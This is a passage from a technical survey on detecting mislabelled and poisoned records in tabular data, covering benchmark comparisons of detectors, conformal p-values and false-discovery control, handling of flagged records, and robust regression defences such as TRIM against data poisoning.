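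Pickler and colleagues recommend the margin of average probabilities because it stayed near the top in all 17 of their tests, ten of which used images. On the seven tables, CTRL missed fewer errors on average, 7.8% against 9.4% for the margin of average probabilities. Most of that lead comes from the cardiotocography data. Pickler and colleagues also used the true error rate to set up CTRL, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. CTRL was much less reliable on images.

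The average margin did better without cross-validation on six of the seven tables, which is surprising because cross-validation is the usual remedy when a model memorises its training labels. Cross-validation did help when the score came only from the end of training and the network had already memorised many wrong labels, as on the human activity data. Stopping earlier also works. When Pickler and colleagues used verified labels for 10% of the records to choose a better stopping point, the loss missed 4% of the errors on that dataset instead of 33%.

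They suggest that cross-validation may have done so poorly because each model learns from fewer records, or because scores from different models may not be comparable. Having fewer records can hardly explain the result on the sensorless drive data, which had 43,882 training records. There, the margin at the end of training missed 0.6% of the errors without cross-validation and 19.0% with it. The result applies to neural networks that learn gradually, and it may not carry over to decision trees.

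Confident learning's class thresholds didn't help. A simpler rule, which flags a record if its most probable class differs from the recorded one, missed fewer errors on six of the seven tables using the same cross-validated probabilities. This comparison puts confident learning at a slight disadvantage because the method normally sets the number of records to flag. If it flags fewer than 20%, the rest of its list is effectively random. Pickler and colleagues repeated the comparison on images, using the number of records that confident learning had flagged, and the margin of average probabilities still did better.

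### A score for flagging nothing

The AQuA benchmark from Goswami and colleagues covers 17 datasets, including six tables about credit card fraud, census incomes, beans, cars, mushrooms and repeat offenders. It introduces errors at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. Besides random errors, it includes two types that depend on the true class and one that depends on the features. The models for the tables are a simple neural network and a transformer designed for tabular data.

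The benchmark compares four detectors. Two are the area under the margin and confident learning. SimiFeat uses the labels of similar records. CINCER relies on a margin, as the area under the margin does, but also looks for training records that explain why a label seems suspicious. These are the average scores on the six tables, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Detector | Random | Asymmetric | Class-dependent | Feature-dependent |
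|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimiFeat | 80.7 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| CINCER | 80.7 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 74.4 |
| Area under the margin | 75.7 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 69.6 |
| Confident learning | 65.3 | 65.4 | 65.9 | 63.7 |

Scores of 75 or 80 look respectable, but the metric is generous. It is a weighted F1, which calculates F1 once for the wrong labels and once for the correct ones, then averages the two according to how many labels there are of each kind. A detector that flags nothing at all has an F1 of zero for the wrong labels and a high one for the correct labels. If a share $c$ of the labels is wrong, its weighted F1 is

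$$\frac{2(1-c)^2}{2-c}$$

This comes to 97.0 with 2% errors, 85.3 with 10% and 45.0 with 40%. The average is 75.8.

Under random noise, the area under the margin method scored between 75.3 and 76.0 on all six tables. It very probably flagged almost nothing. SimiFeat and CINCER scored about five points higher on average than flagging no records would, and confident learning scored well below flagging no records.

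This also explains why the two benchmarks seem to contradict each other. The average margin was among the better methods for Pickler and colleagues, who set the number of records it should flag. In AQuA, the detector set its own cut-off. It may have ranked the records well there too, but a good ranking doesn't help if the cut-off lies beyond the end of the list.

Confident learning did badly in two benchmarks but was competitive in a third, by Ali and colleagues. They used only its ranking, with probabilities from a logistic regression, while the other two benchmarks used neural networks and its thresholds. A result for confident learning therefore means little unless the base model and the method of selecting records are also reported.

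### Random errors and realistic errors

Random noise is easy to produce, which is probably why most studies use it. George and colleagues warn that testing detectors only on artificial errors may lead to wrong conclusions about how they perform on real ones. They designed their benchmark around the difference between artificial and real errors, using ten text datasets and nine tabular datasets. It compares ten detectors, including confident learning, the area under the margin, self-influence and gradient agreement, using the same features and base model.

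In the random condition, each record has a 30% chance of receiving a new label drawn at random from all the classes. The realistic condition uses hand-written rules like those a company might use to label data cheaply. For example, a bank could have one rule that labels a loan as a default after two missed payments and another that does so after a call from a debt collector. Errors concentrate where the rules conflict or fit badly, so the errors depend on the features.

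The two conditions also differ in the number of errors. The random condition makes only about 15% of the labels wrong, because all nine tables have two classes and a label drawn at random can be the correct one. The rules mislabelled between 10% and 46%, depending on the table. A detector may do worse on the rules because of the pattern of the errors or because there are more of them. George and colleagues couldn't tune each method individually, so they don't claim to have found a definitive ranking.

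The clearest comparison of random and human errors comes from images. Pickler and colleagues tested the same network on the same set of small images with each kind of error. The margin of average probabilities missed 5.7% of the errors when 50% of the labels were randomly wrong, 12.6% when human annotators had mislabelled about 40%, and 23.4% when they had mislabelled 9%. However, a lower error rate also makes the task harder because fewer records may be flagged. On tables, they tested only random errors.

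AQuA includes feature-dependent errors in tables, and Goswami and colleagues conclude from all their datasets that these are harder to detect than random errors. On the six tables, SimiFeat's average score fell from 80.7 with random errors to 74.6 with feature-dependent ones. The score for the area under the margin fell by the same amount, from 75.7 to 69.6, although this method seems to have flagged almost nothing in either condition. When a method flags nothing, its score depends only on the number of errors, so the number of errors probably differed between the conditions. SimiFeat's lead stayed at five points, so its lower score is little evidence that feature-dependent errors are harder for it to detect.

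However, the ranking of the detectors can change with the type of noise. On the credit card data, confident learning scored lowest of the four detectors under random noise and highest under each of the other three types. This may not be chance, because fraud is rare and confident learning's thresholds are designed to handle rare classes. Someone who chose a detector for this table by testing with random errors would have rejected confident learning.

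### From better detection to a better model

Goswami and colleagues also removed the flagged records, retrained the networks and measured their weighted F1 on test data. Averaged over the six tables, F1 was 89.4 with no added errors and 86.5 with random errors added and left in. Filtering lowered the average further whichever detector they used, to 86.3 with CINCER, 86.0 with the area under the margin, 84.3 with SimiFeat and 73.1 with confident learning.

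The result was much the same for asymmetric and feature-dependent errors. With class-dependent errors, CINCER scored 0.2 points higher than doing nothing. Goswami and colleagues explain that neural networks tolerate label noise fairly well. Random errors had lowered the score by only about three points, so the detectors could recover little and could easily lower it by more than that by discarding correct records. In an extreme case, confident learning reduced the score on the bean data from 91.9 to 57.2 with no added errors.

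A better detection score didn't reliably lead to a better model. SimiFeat scored five points higher than the area under the margin at finding random errors, but the networks trained after its filtering did worse on average, mainly because of the bean data. Filtering also had large effects on some datasets that don't show in the averages. With class-dependent errors, SimiFeat raised the model's score from 54.3 to 66.2 on the repeat-offender data but lowered it from 99.6 to 66.6 on the credit card data.

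George and colleagues argue that detection accuracy is too narrow a measure because some records matter more than others. Besides AUROC, they measure class balance after filtering and the final model's test loss after either removing suspicious records or correcting the 10% with the lowest trust scores.

### The method families side by side

The table below also includes detectors for numeric targets and whole records, which these benchmarks mostly omit. The results come from different tests, so they show where a family of methods is strong or weak but can't be used to rank the families.

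| Method family | What it measures | Where it did well | Where it failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled residual | Distance from a predicted number, allowing for uncertainty | Simulated tables with uneven uncertainty; politeness ratings | Drifting air-quality sensor; small errors | About 35 model fits with filtering |
| Out-of-sample probability or margin | How improbable the recorded class is | With logistic regression, about level with a combination of eight detectors | With neural networks, usually behind averages over training | One fit per part of the table |
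| Confident learning with thresholds | The same probability, compared with what is normal for the class | Credit card fraud with non-random errors | Bean varieties; letters | One fit per part of the table |
| Average over training | How slowly a model fits the recorded label | Most tables with random errors and a known error rate | In AQuA, where it flagged almost nothing | One training run |
| Clustering of training histories (CTRL) | Which records have similar scores during training | Cardiotocography; satellite data | Many image tests | One training run, plus clustering |
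| Neighbour disagreement | Whether similar records have the same label | Joint best on AQuA's tables | Repeat offenders with random errors, no better than an empty list | A distance search, often without training |
| General outlier detection | How isolated a record's features are | Heavily corrupted cells; some easily isolated poison | Wrong labels with ordinary features | Low |
| Reconstruction of every cell (Picket) | How badly the other columns predict each value | Restaurant records with large simulated errors | Small real errors in the food data | Hours on a data-centre GPU for a mid-sized table |
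| Combination of detectors | Weighted or joint judgement of several methods | Often ahead of single methods in the test of 20 | Chess positions, where confident learning alone was better | The cost of every member |

### Errors that the benchmarks leave out

Some labels are wrong for reasons that aren't recorded in any column. Goswami and colleagues mention sepsis, whose medical definition has changed, so labels in older hospital data no longer match current guidelines. The genetic-variant tables in the study by Ali and colleagues have a related problem, because doctors revise their interpretation of a variant. If only the interpretation changes and not the features, a detector can find an outdated label only where enough similar records already have the new label.

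Almost none of these comparisons test deliberate poisoning. George and colleagues expressly exclude it, and Nazaretyan and colleagues describe their subject as mislabelled data, not attacks. Ali, Pickler, Goswami and their colleagues all change labels by a fixed procedure, so no attacker selects records to alter a particular prediction or avoid detection. They also leave the features unchanged and add no records, so their tests include nothing like loan D, the loan that never existed. The comparison that Liu and colleagues ran for Picket did include poisoned records.

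## Thresholds, false alarms and the treatment of flagged records

A trust score only ranks records. To act on it, someone has to choose a cut-off and decide what to do with the records beyond it. Both decisions depend on how many records are wrong, which they usually don't know.

### Base rates

Suppose 500 of the 100,000 records in a table are poisoned. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good records. That makes 450 correct alarms and 4,975 false ones, so only 8.3% of the 5,425 alarms are right. In general, with a contamination rate $\pi$, a recall $R$ and a false-positive rate $F$,

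$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

Raising recall to 100% would increase precision to only 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.45% would increase it to 50%.

Even a very low false-positive rate may not be low enough when the records being sought are rare. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which examines errors in AI-generated labels, a model had to identify remote jobs in a set of job postings. In one group, it wrongly flagged 10 of 3,502 non-remote postings, or 0.3%. But the group had only 60 remote postings and the model caught 16 of them, so 10 of its 26 flags were wrong.

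Some methods can decide which records to flag without knowing the contamination rate. Pleiss and colleagues assign a random subset of records to an invented extra class, so that these records are known to be mislabelled, and use their area-under-the-margin scores to set the cut-off. George and colleagues point out that this works only if the invented errors resemble the real ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, flag a record if the model's gradients suggest it would fit better under the nearest other class. Their rule needs no threshold, but they tested it on images and text, not tables. Neither method limits the share of flags that are false.

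### Conformal p-values

A *conformal p-value* does allow such a limit. It requires $n$ correct reference records that the model did not train on. If a higher score $s$ means a more suspicious record, then

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{reference records with a score of at least } s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

With 999 reference loans, four of which score at least as high as the new loan, $p$ is 0.005. If the new loan is correct and comes from the same source as the reference loans, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of a p-value this low. The p-values are valid for any model, but those from a poor model seldom identify the errors.

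In a table of 100,000 loans, about 500 correct ones would have a p-value of 0.005 or less. A more useful approach is therefore to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged records that are correct. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a chosen limit $\alpha$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $l$ for which the $l$-th p-value is at most $\alpha l/m$, and flags the first $l$ records. If $\alpha$ is 10% and the procedure flags 500 of 100,000 loans, the cut-off is 0.0005. About 50 correct loans fall below that, which is 10% of the 500. Since no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, the bank would need at least 1,999 reference loans to reach this cut-off.

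All the p-values use the same reference records, so they aren't independent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate, but only on average over many possible reference sets. A bank has one reference set, and an unlucky one can produce too many false alarms every time it is used. The paper also provides stricter p-values that remain valid for, say, 95% of reference sets, though using them sometimes means finding fewer outliers. The dependence can invalidate other procedures, such as Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. When the batch is three times the size of the reference set, Fisher's method raises a false alarm in 20.5% of clean batches instead of the intended 5%.

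### Errors among the reference records

Zhou and colleagues tried this procedure on their simulated table with uneven uncertainty. They used 200 records each for training, reference and testing, lowered 10% of the test targets by 3, and set a limit of 10% on the false discovery rate. They then repeated the experiment with the same share of errors in the training and reference records too. The table shows averages over 50 runs with a random forest.

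| Score | Errors found, clean reference | False discovery rate | Errors found, contaminated reference | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residual | 31% | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| Rescaled residual $S_a$ | 71% | 13% | 5% | 1% |

Detection fell sharply, and false alarms became rarer. The p-value measures how unusual a record is compared with the reference records, so a wrong record is no longer unusual when 10% of the reference records are wrong in the same way.

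A simple count explains the 5%. With 200 tests and a limit of 10%, a record with a p-value of 0.005 is flagged only if at least ten records have p-values that low. In practice, the procedure flagged only records that outranked the whole reference set. That set contained 20 wrong records, so a given wrong test record had a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of outranking all of them. The algorithm as Zhou and colleagues print it omits the 1s from the formula above, so records that outrank the whole reference set have a p-value of zero and are always flagged. The omission may also be why the false discovery rate exceeded 10% with clean data.

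The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which here means that a correct new record is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Wrong reference records with high scores push correct new records down the ranking and make their p-values too large. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that the test is too cautious as long as the wrong reference records tend to have higher scores than the correct ones. If they have lower scores, the test can raise more false alarms than the guarantee allows.

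Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, studied a related task, selecting candidates whose unknown value exceeds a threshold. When the errors in the reference values averaged zero, the selection procedure lost more than 20% of its power to find good candidates. When the reference values drifted upwards, it exceeded its limit on false discoveries. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) describes a further risk, an attack that disrupts the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when it uses conformal p-values.

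Deleting the most suspicious reference records without checking them raises the false-alarm rate, because some of them are correct and the remaining records understate how much correct records vary. Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on six image datasets with 3% contamination and an intended false-alarm rate of 1%. The actual rate was 0.5% with the contaminated reference set and 2.7% after unchecked deletion. When they checked the 50 most suspicious records and removed only the confirmed outliers, the rate was 1.0%, and the test found about 50% more outliers than with the contaminated set.

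On the "shuttle" table, with 3% contamination, checking 40 to 50 records made detection almost as good as using a perfectly clean reference set. Using the same effort to build a small, randomly chosen clean set worked much worse. With 50 reference records, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, so a test at the 2% level can flag only records that rank above all 50.

### Tuning the cut-off on validation data

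A more common way to choose a cut-off is to try several, train a model on the remaining records each time, and keep the cut-off with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. George and colleagues tried removing between 0% and 90% of the records in steps of 10 percentage points. When the validation labels contained the same kind of errors as the training labels, filtering did not improve on training with all the records, and the lowest validation loss usually came from removing nothing. With correct validation labels, filtering improved the final model most of the time.

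A small calculation shows why. Suppose a group of loans has a true default risk of 4%, and a clerk flips 10% of the labels at random. The recorded default rate is then 13.2%. A model trained on all the records predicts 13.2%, and a model trained after perfect filtering predicts 4%. These are their average losses, using $-\log$ of the probability of the recorded label:

| Validation labels | Trained on everything | Trained after perfect filtering |
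|---|---|---|
| With the same errors | 0.390 | 0.460 |
| Correct | 0.217 | 0.168 |

The worse model scores higher on the noisy validation set because it also predicts the errors. Searching for the highest $R^2$ in the numeric case has the same weakness when the errors tend to be in one direction.

George and colleagues regard the need for clean validation data as a fundamental flaw of filtering. They think it is wasteful to pay for verified labels and use them only to choose a cut-off and a few other settings. The verified records could instead be used to train the final model directly, or to estimate how far to trust each of the other records, which George and colleagues call biquality learning. They did not test this alternative in their benchmark. Their argument probably holds for a few thousand verified records and less so for a few hundred. Among 200 verified loans with a default rate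 of 4%, there would be about eight defaults, which is very little to train a model on. Eight defaults are also thin evidence for choosing a cut-off, but choosing a single number takes less data than training a model.

### Rare classes and rare records

False alarms are spread unevenly over a table. George and colleagues found that filtering usually lowered the ratio of the smallest class to the largest, probably because correct records from a small class tend to get low trust scores. In the base-rate example, a default rate of 4% would mean about 3,980 genuine defaults among the good records, and the detector's 4,975 false alarms could include all of them.

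George and colleagues found no consistent benefit from filtering class by class, for example by keeping the most trusted half of each class. It made little difference on most datasets and slightly improved or worsened results on the others.

One possible reason is that removing the same share of each class suits only classes with equal error rates. In the confident learning example, an estimated 200 of the 1,000 "default" labels were wrong, but only 90 of the 9,000 "repaid" labels were. Removing 2.9% of each class would delete 29 "default" records and leave at least 171 mislabelled ones. It would also delete 261 "repaid" records, at least 171 of them correctly labelled.

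Filtering by class also doesn't protect rare records *within* a class, such as the boat loans among the repaid ones, or the speakers of minority languages whose correct records Picket discarded. *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Khan and colleagues, 2024) examines which rows common error detectors flag in five datasets, to see whether data problems vary with sex, race and age. A bank can do a similar check by calculating the share of records flagged in each group before it deletes any.

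### What happens to a flagged record

The best treatment depends on how harmful a mistaken flag is. The table below shows five treatments applied to the 5,425 flagged records, assuming that there are two classes and that each poisoned record has a flipped label.

| Treatment | The 450 poisoned records | The 4,975 good records |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | Gone | Gone |
| Delete the label, keep the features | False label gone | Correct label gone |
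| Switch the label | Corrected | Now wrong |
| Halve the record's weight in training | Count as 225 | Count as 2,487.5 |
| Human review | Corrected, if the reviewer is right | Unchanged, but each takes time |

Switching flagged labels automatically is the riskiest option. It would turn a table with 500 wrong labels into one with 5,025. Relabelling makes sense when precision is high, or when the new label comes from someone who has looked up the correct one.

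George and colleagues note that deletion is harmless if enough representative correct records remain. Losing a random 5% of the good records would hardly matter, but detectors remove improbable records. In the earlier example of an error-free table, deleting the loans that confident learning flagged would train the next model to predict that the safe loans never default and the risky ones always do, when the real default risks are 4% and 60%.

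Keeping the features and dropping only the label preserves the mix of loans in the table, and methods that learn from partly labelled data can still use the record. This assumes that the features are correct, but an injected record like loan D has false features as well as a false label.

Down-weighting suspect records avoids a hard cutoff, so borderline records still contribute to training. However, poisoned records also keep some influence, and an attacker who expects them to get half weight can inject twice as many. Biquality methods can reweight or relabel each suspect record individually, but they rely heavily on clean trusted data, where a single wrong record may do more damage than one in the suspect data.

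Human review does the least harm per mistake but takes the most labour. At five minutes per record, checking all 5,425 flagged records would take about 450 hours, or one hour for each poisoned record found. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly changed 2% of the good records, they would add about 100 errors. Pickler and colleagues assume perfect relabelling in their benchmark so that only the choice of records affects the result.

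### Spending a limited review budget

The budget for manual review can determine the cut-off. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) uses its threshold only to control how many handwriting samples people review. The reviewers fix or remove faulty samples and keep those that are merely hard to read.

Targeted review generally beats random review. On most datasets, George and colleagues improved the final model more by giving true labels to the 10% least trusted records than to a random 10%. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) also reports that choosing which labels to check in a principled way is more effective than double-checking at random. Its analysis of repeated checks assumes that annotation errors are rare and independent, which would not be true for a bank whose default column is always out of date.

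*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) covers the case where a model supplies most of the labels. Its method sends the records the model is least certain about to experts and guarantees that, with high probability, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset stays small. How much this reduces expert labelling depends on how good the measure of uncertainty is. If the model is confidently wrong about many records, experts have to label more records to keep the guarantee.

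Reviewing only suspicious records misses errors that the model has learned as normal. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined 400,000 labelled document images whose category boundaries had never been specified. The resulting errors were frequent and systematic, so a model trained on the labels was confident in the wrong labels. The audit concluded that measuring the error rate required human review.

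It therefore makes sense to spend part of the budget on records drawn at random from the unflagged ones. A sample of a few hundred would expose an error that affects 10% of the table, but it would probably include none of the 50 poisoned records that remain among the 94,575 unflagged ones in the base-rate example. Even a sample of 1,000 has only about a 40% chance of including at least one.

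## Corrupted records that distort the checking model

A residual check usually fits its model to the same table it is checking, including the wrong records. Those records pull the model's predictions towards their false values, which makes the records look less unusual than they are. For linear regression by least squares, a short derivation gives the exact size of this effect.

### Leverage

Let $X$ be the matrix of features, with one row per record, and $y$ the column of recorded targets. Least squares chooses the coefficients $\hat\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, so the predictions are

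$$\hat y=X\hat\beta=Hy\qquad\text{with}\qquad H=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

and the residuals are

$$r=y-\hat y=(I-H)y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $H$ depends only on the features. Its entry $h_{ij}$ is the amount by which the prediction for record $i$ rises when the target of record $j$ rises by 1. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$, or $h_i$ for short, is the leverage of record $i$, and it lies between 0 and 1.

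Suppose a clerk enters the loss on one loan $a$ too high. The prediction for that loan rises by $h_ia$, so its residual changes by only

$$a-h_ia=(1-h_i)a$$

The error also changes the residual of every other record $j$, by $-h_{ji}a$.

The leverages in a table add up to the number of coefficients in the model. With ten coefficients and 10,000 loans, the average leverage is 0.001, so for a typical loan nearly all of the clerk's error shows up in the residual. Records with unusual features have higher leverage. If the table has only one loan for a fishing boat and the model has a separate column for fishing boats, that loan has a leverage of 1, and the model fits it perfectly whatever loss the clerk enters.

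Leaving the record out solves this problem. In least squares, the residual from a model fitted to all the other records equals $r_i/(1-h_i)$. The clerk's error therefore changes it by $(1-h_i)a/(1-h_i)=a$, the full amount. (The boat loan is still impossible to check, because the other loans contain no information about boats.)

### Masking and swamping

Leaving out one record doesn't help when several wrong records support each other. Take a cell of the table, meaning a group of records with identical features, and a model that predicts the average of the cell. The genuine records have the value 0 and the injected ones have the value 1. These are the sizes of the leave-one-out residuals:

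| Records in the cell | Each genuine record | Each injected record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 genuine, 5 injected | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| 5 genuine, 10 injected | 0.71 | 0.36 |

In the larger cell, holding out one injected record leaves four ones among 24 values, so the prediction is 0.17 and the record stands out. In the smaller cell, nine ones remain among 14 values, so the prediction is 0.64 and the check flags the genuine records. With $g$ genuine and $b$ injected records, the residuals are $b/(g+b-1)$ for the genuine records and $g/(g+b-1)$ for the injected ones, so the records in the smaller group look more suspect.

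Statisticians call it *masking* when bad records shift the fitted model so that those records no longer look unusual, and *swamping* when the shift makes good records look unusual.

Ordinary cross-validation has the same weakness. Holding out a random fifth of the small cell removes two injected records and one genuine record on average, so the remaining records still include two injected ones for every genuine one. Holding out all ten injected records would expose them, but the five genuine records would look just as false if they were held out instead.

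A group of bad records can also mask itself without being a majority, if its features give it enough leverage. Suppose 90 genuine records have a target of 0, an attacker injects ten identical records far away from them, and the model is a straight line through the origin. Without the injected records the slope would be 0 and every residual would be 0. With them, the slope is 1:

| Records | Feature | Target | Size of residual | Leave-one-out |
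|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 genuine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 genuine | −1 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 genuine | −2 or 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 injected | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1.1 |

Each injected record has a leverage of 0.09, so if only one were wrong, its residual would contain 91% of the error. But the injected records are all wrong in the same way, and their combined leverage is 0.91, so each residual contains only 9% of the error. As a result, the ten records that look most suspicious are all genuine.

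*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces masking in statistics back to work from 1980. It notes that masking between two records depends on their residuals, their leverages and the off-diagonal entries of $H$, which measure how much each record supports the other's prediction. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) simulates ten clustered records among 100 and warns that a leave-one-out diagnostic will probably miss many of them.

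One remedy is to calculate leverage from a majority of records that lie close together, so that a distant group can't lower its own leverage. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) does this, but cautions that the method may also delete good records with unusual features. This remedy would expose the injected records at 10 in the example above, but not those in the small cell, where genuine and injected records have the same features.

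### TRIM

Trimmed regression tries to fit the model without the bad records. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, developed a version called TRIM for linear regression on poisoned data. If a table of $N$ records has $n$ genuine ones and $p$ injected ones, TRIM looks for the coefficients $\theta$ and the set $\mathcal I$ of $n$ records that together give the lowest loss:

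$$\min_{\theta,\,\mathcal I}\;\mathcal L(D^{\mathcal I},\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad|\mathcal I|=n$$

Here $D^{\mathcal I}$ is the part of the table in the set, and $\mathcal L$ is its mean squared residual plus an optional penalty on large coefficients. There are 17 trillion ways to choose 90 records out of 100, so TRIM doesn't try them all. It alternates between fitting and selecting:

1. Fit the model to $n$ records chosen at random.
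2. Calculate the residuals of all $N$ records and select the $n$ smallest.
3. Refit the model to the selected records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Neither selecting nor refitting can raise the loss, and the number of possible sets is finite, so the procedure always ends. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most. The basic idea is much older than TRIM. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) traces it to Legendre, who published the method of least squares.

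TRIM needs to know $p$, and it assumes that $p$ is smaller than $n$. (The filtering loop of Zhou and colleagues also removes records and refits, but it searches for the share to remove.)

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. Between 4% and 20% of the training records were poisoned, and the strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error by up to 155.7. With TRIM, the error was at most about 1% higher than without poisoning. Older methods did much worse. In one test on house prices, the attack multiplied the error by 60, and RANSAC reduced it to 4.66 times the clean error. Huber regression, which gives large residuals less weight than squaring would, made the error 3.28 times as high as with no defence. However, the researchers gave TRIM the true number of injected records, which a bank wouldn't know.

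TRIM also has a proven error bound. Let $\alpha = p/n$ be the ratio of poisoned to genuine records. If TRIM finds the set of $n$ records with the lowest loss and uses no penalty, its model fits at least $(1-\alpha)n$ of the genuine records with a mean squared error at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times that of a regression on clean data. This holds because the $n$ genuine records are one of the sets TRIM could choose, so the best set can't have a higher loss than they do. At least $n-p$ of the records in the best set are genuine, and even if they account for all of its squared error, their average is at most $n/(n-p)$ times the set's average. When $\alpha$ is 20%, the factor is 1.25.

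The bound holds regardless of how the attacker chose the records, but it does not cover the remaining $p$ genuine records. It also applies only to the best set, which TRIM may not find.

### Where trimming fails

The straight-line example shows how TRIM can get stuck. Suppose TRIM is given the correct number of false records, ten out of 100. A random starting set contains about nine of the injected records, so the first slope is close to 1. The genuine records at −2 and 2 have the largest residuals, so TRIM discards them. After refitting, the slope is 1.04 and the same ten records still have the largest residuals, so TRIM stops with all the injected records in its training set. The mean squared residual of that set is 0.76, whereas discarding the injected records would have reduced it to zero.

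*Iterative Least Trimmed Squares for Mixed Linear Regression* (2019) analyses the same alternation on tables where different records follow different true relationships. The procedure converges to the closest of these relationships if it starts near enough, so the paper adds a separate step to find a good starting point.

A wrong guess of the contamination rate also makes the model less accurate. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned three tables at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest when the assumed rate was correct. Lower guesses left poisoned records in the table, and higher ones removed good records along with the poisoned ones.

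iTrim runs TRIM at several assumed poisoning rates and compares the training loss at each. On the warfarin data, the loss fell by several orders of magnitude up to the true rate and hardly at all after that. iTrim therefore picks the first rate at which the loss has levelled off. It doesn't pick the rate with the lowest loss, because the loss keeps falling as TRIM removes more records. In tests on 26 datasets, with both methods allowing for up to 14% poison, iTrim consistently did better than TRIM.

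On the warfarin data, 2% of poisoned records raised the median error of seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim reduced it to 8.51. An attacker could plausibly supply that many records, since the 59 contributors provided 1.7% each on average. The loss levels off so clearly because the attack kept realistic features and moved each target to the far end of its range. Milder poison would presumably leave a less visible bend in the loss.

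Huber regression resisted this attack almost perfectly even without iTrim, with an error of 8.46 instead of 8.40. It had failed against the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, most versions of which also changed the features. That fits the theory, because Huber regression limits the influence of large residuals but not leverage.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against these defences in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. They consider an attacker who accepts less damage per record to keep the poison close to the genuine data. They tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for unusual directions in the records' gradients, against this kind of poison on four datasets, including the loan data on which TRIM had done so well.

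When the attacker put nearly all the emphasis on stealth, most of the defences made predictions worse than training on all the records, because discarding good records did more harm than removing bad ones did good. Such an attack does less damage to begin with, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers can make up for this by adding more records, for example if they control many sensors of the same make. They also assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data and the model.

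In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned records when they made up about 24% of the table, even though it was given their number. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest this is probably because so many poisoned records shift the model until the genuine records have errors as large or larger. This is another case of masking and swamping, but 24% isn't a general limit, since ten records in 100 were enough in the straight-line example.

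Proda, a defence from *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), fits models to many random groups of records, trims and refits each one, and keeps the model with the lowest error. With 20% poison, a random group of ten records has an 11% chance of being entirely clean, so a few dozen groups will almost certainly include a clean one. With 40% poison, the chance falls to 0.6%. In tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, Proda, much like TRIM and SEVER, did well only when there was little poison.

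Their own proposal, BayesClean, doesn't need to know the contamination rate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a variance as well as a value:

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac1\beta+x^\top\Sigma x$$

The term $1/\beta$ is the estimated noise in the targets. The other term, in which $\Sigma$ describes the uncertainty about the coefficients, is larger for records with high leverage. BayesClean removes records that lie more than a fixed number of standard deviations from their predictions. Poison that conflicts with the genuine data raises the noise estimate, which widens the accepted range and protects good records from removal. The wider range may also let mild poison through. BayesClean did better than most other defences when poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, and about as well when there was little poison.

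Another approach looks for a pattern that the poisoned records share. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) describes such a test, which runs on the raw data before training. Its theory covers linear regression and a single common pattern. According to the paper, attackers could use the same analysis to make poisoned records harder to detect.

### What robust regression can guarantee

Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*, state that every robust method that judges whole records needs at least half of them to be clean. If most records are bad, they can follow a relationship of their own, and nothing in the table shows which relationship is real. Errors that don't follow a shared pattern are less dangerous. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation* cites proofs that iterative trimming can find the right coefficients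 even as the share of wrong targets approaches 100%, if those targets are chosen without regard to the rest of the data.

More than half the records in a table can contain an error even when very few entries are wrong. If 1% of all entries are wrong at random and each record has 102 entries, 64% of the records contain at least one error. Centofanti and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of single entries as well as of whole records, so that the model can still use the other 101 entries in a record with one typing error.

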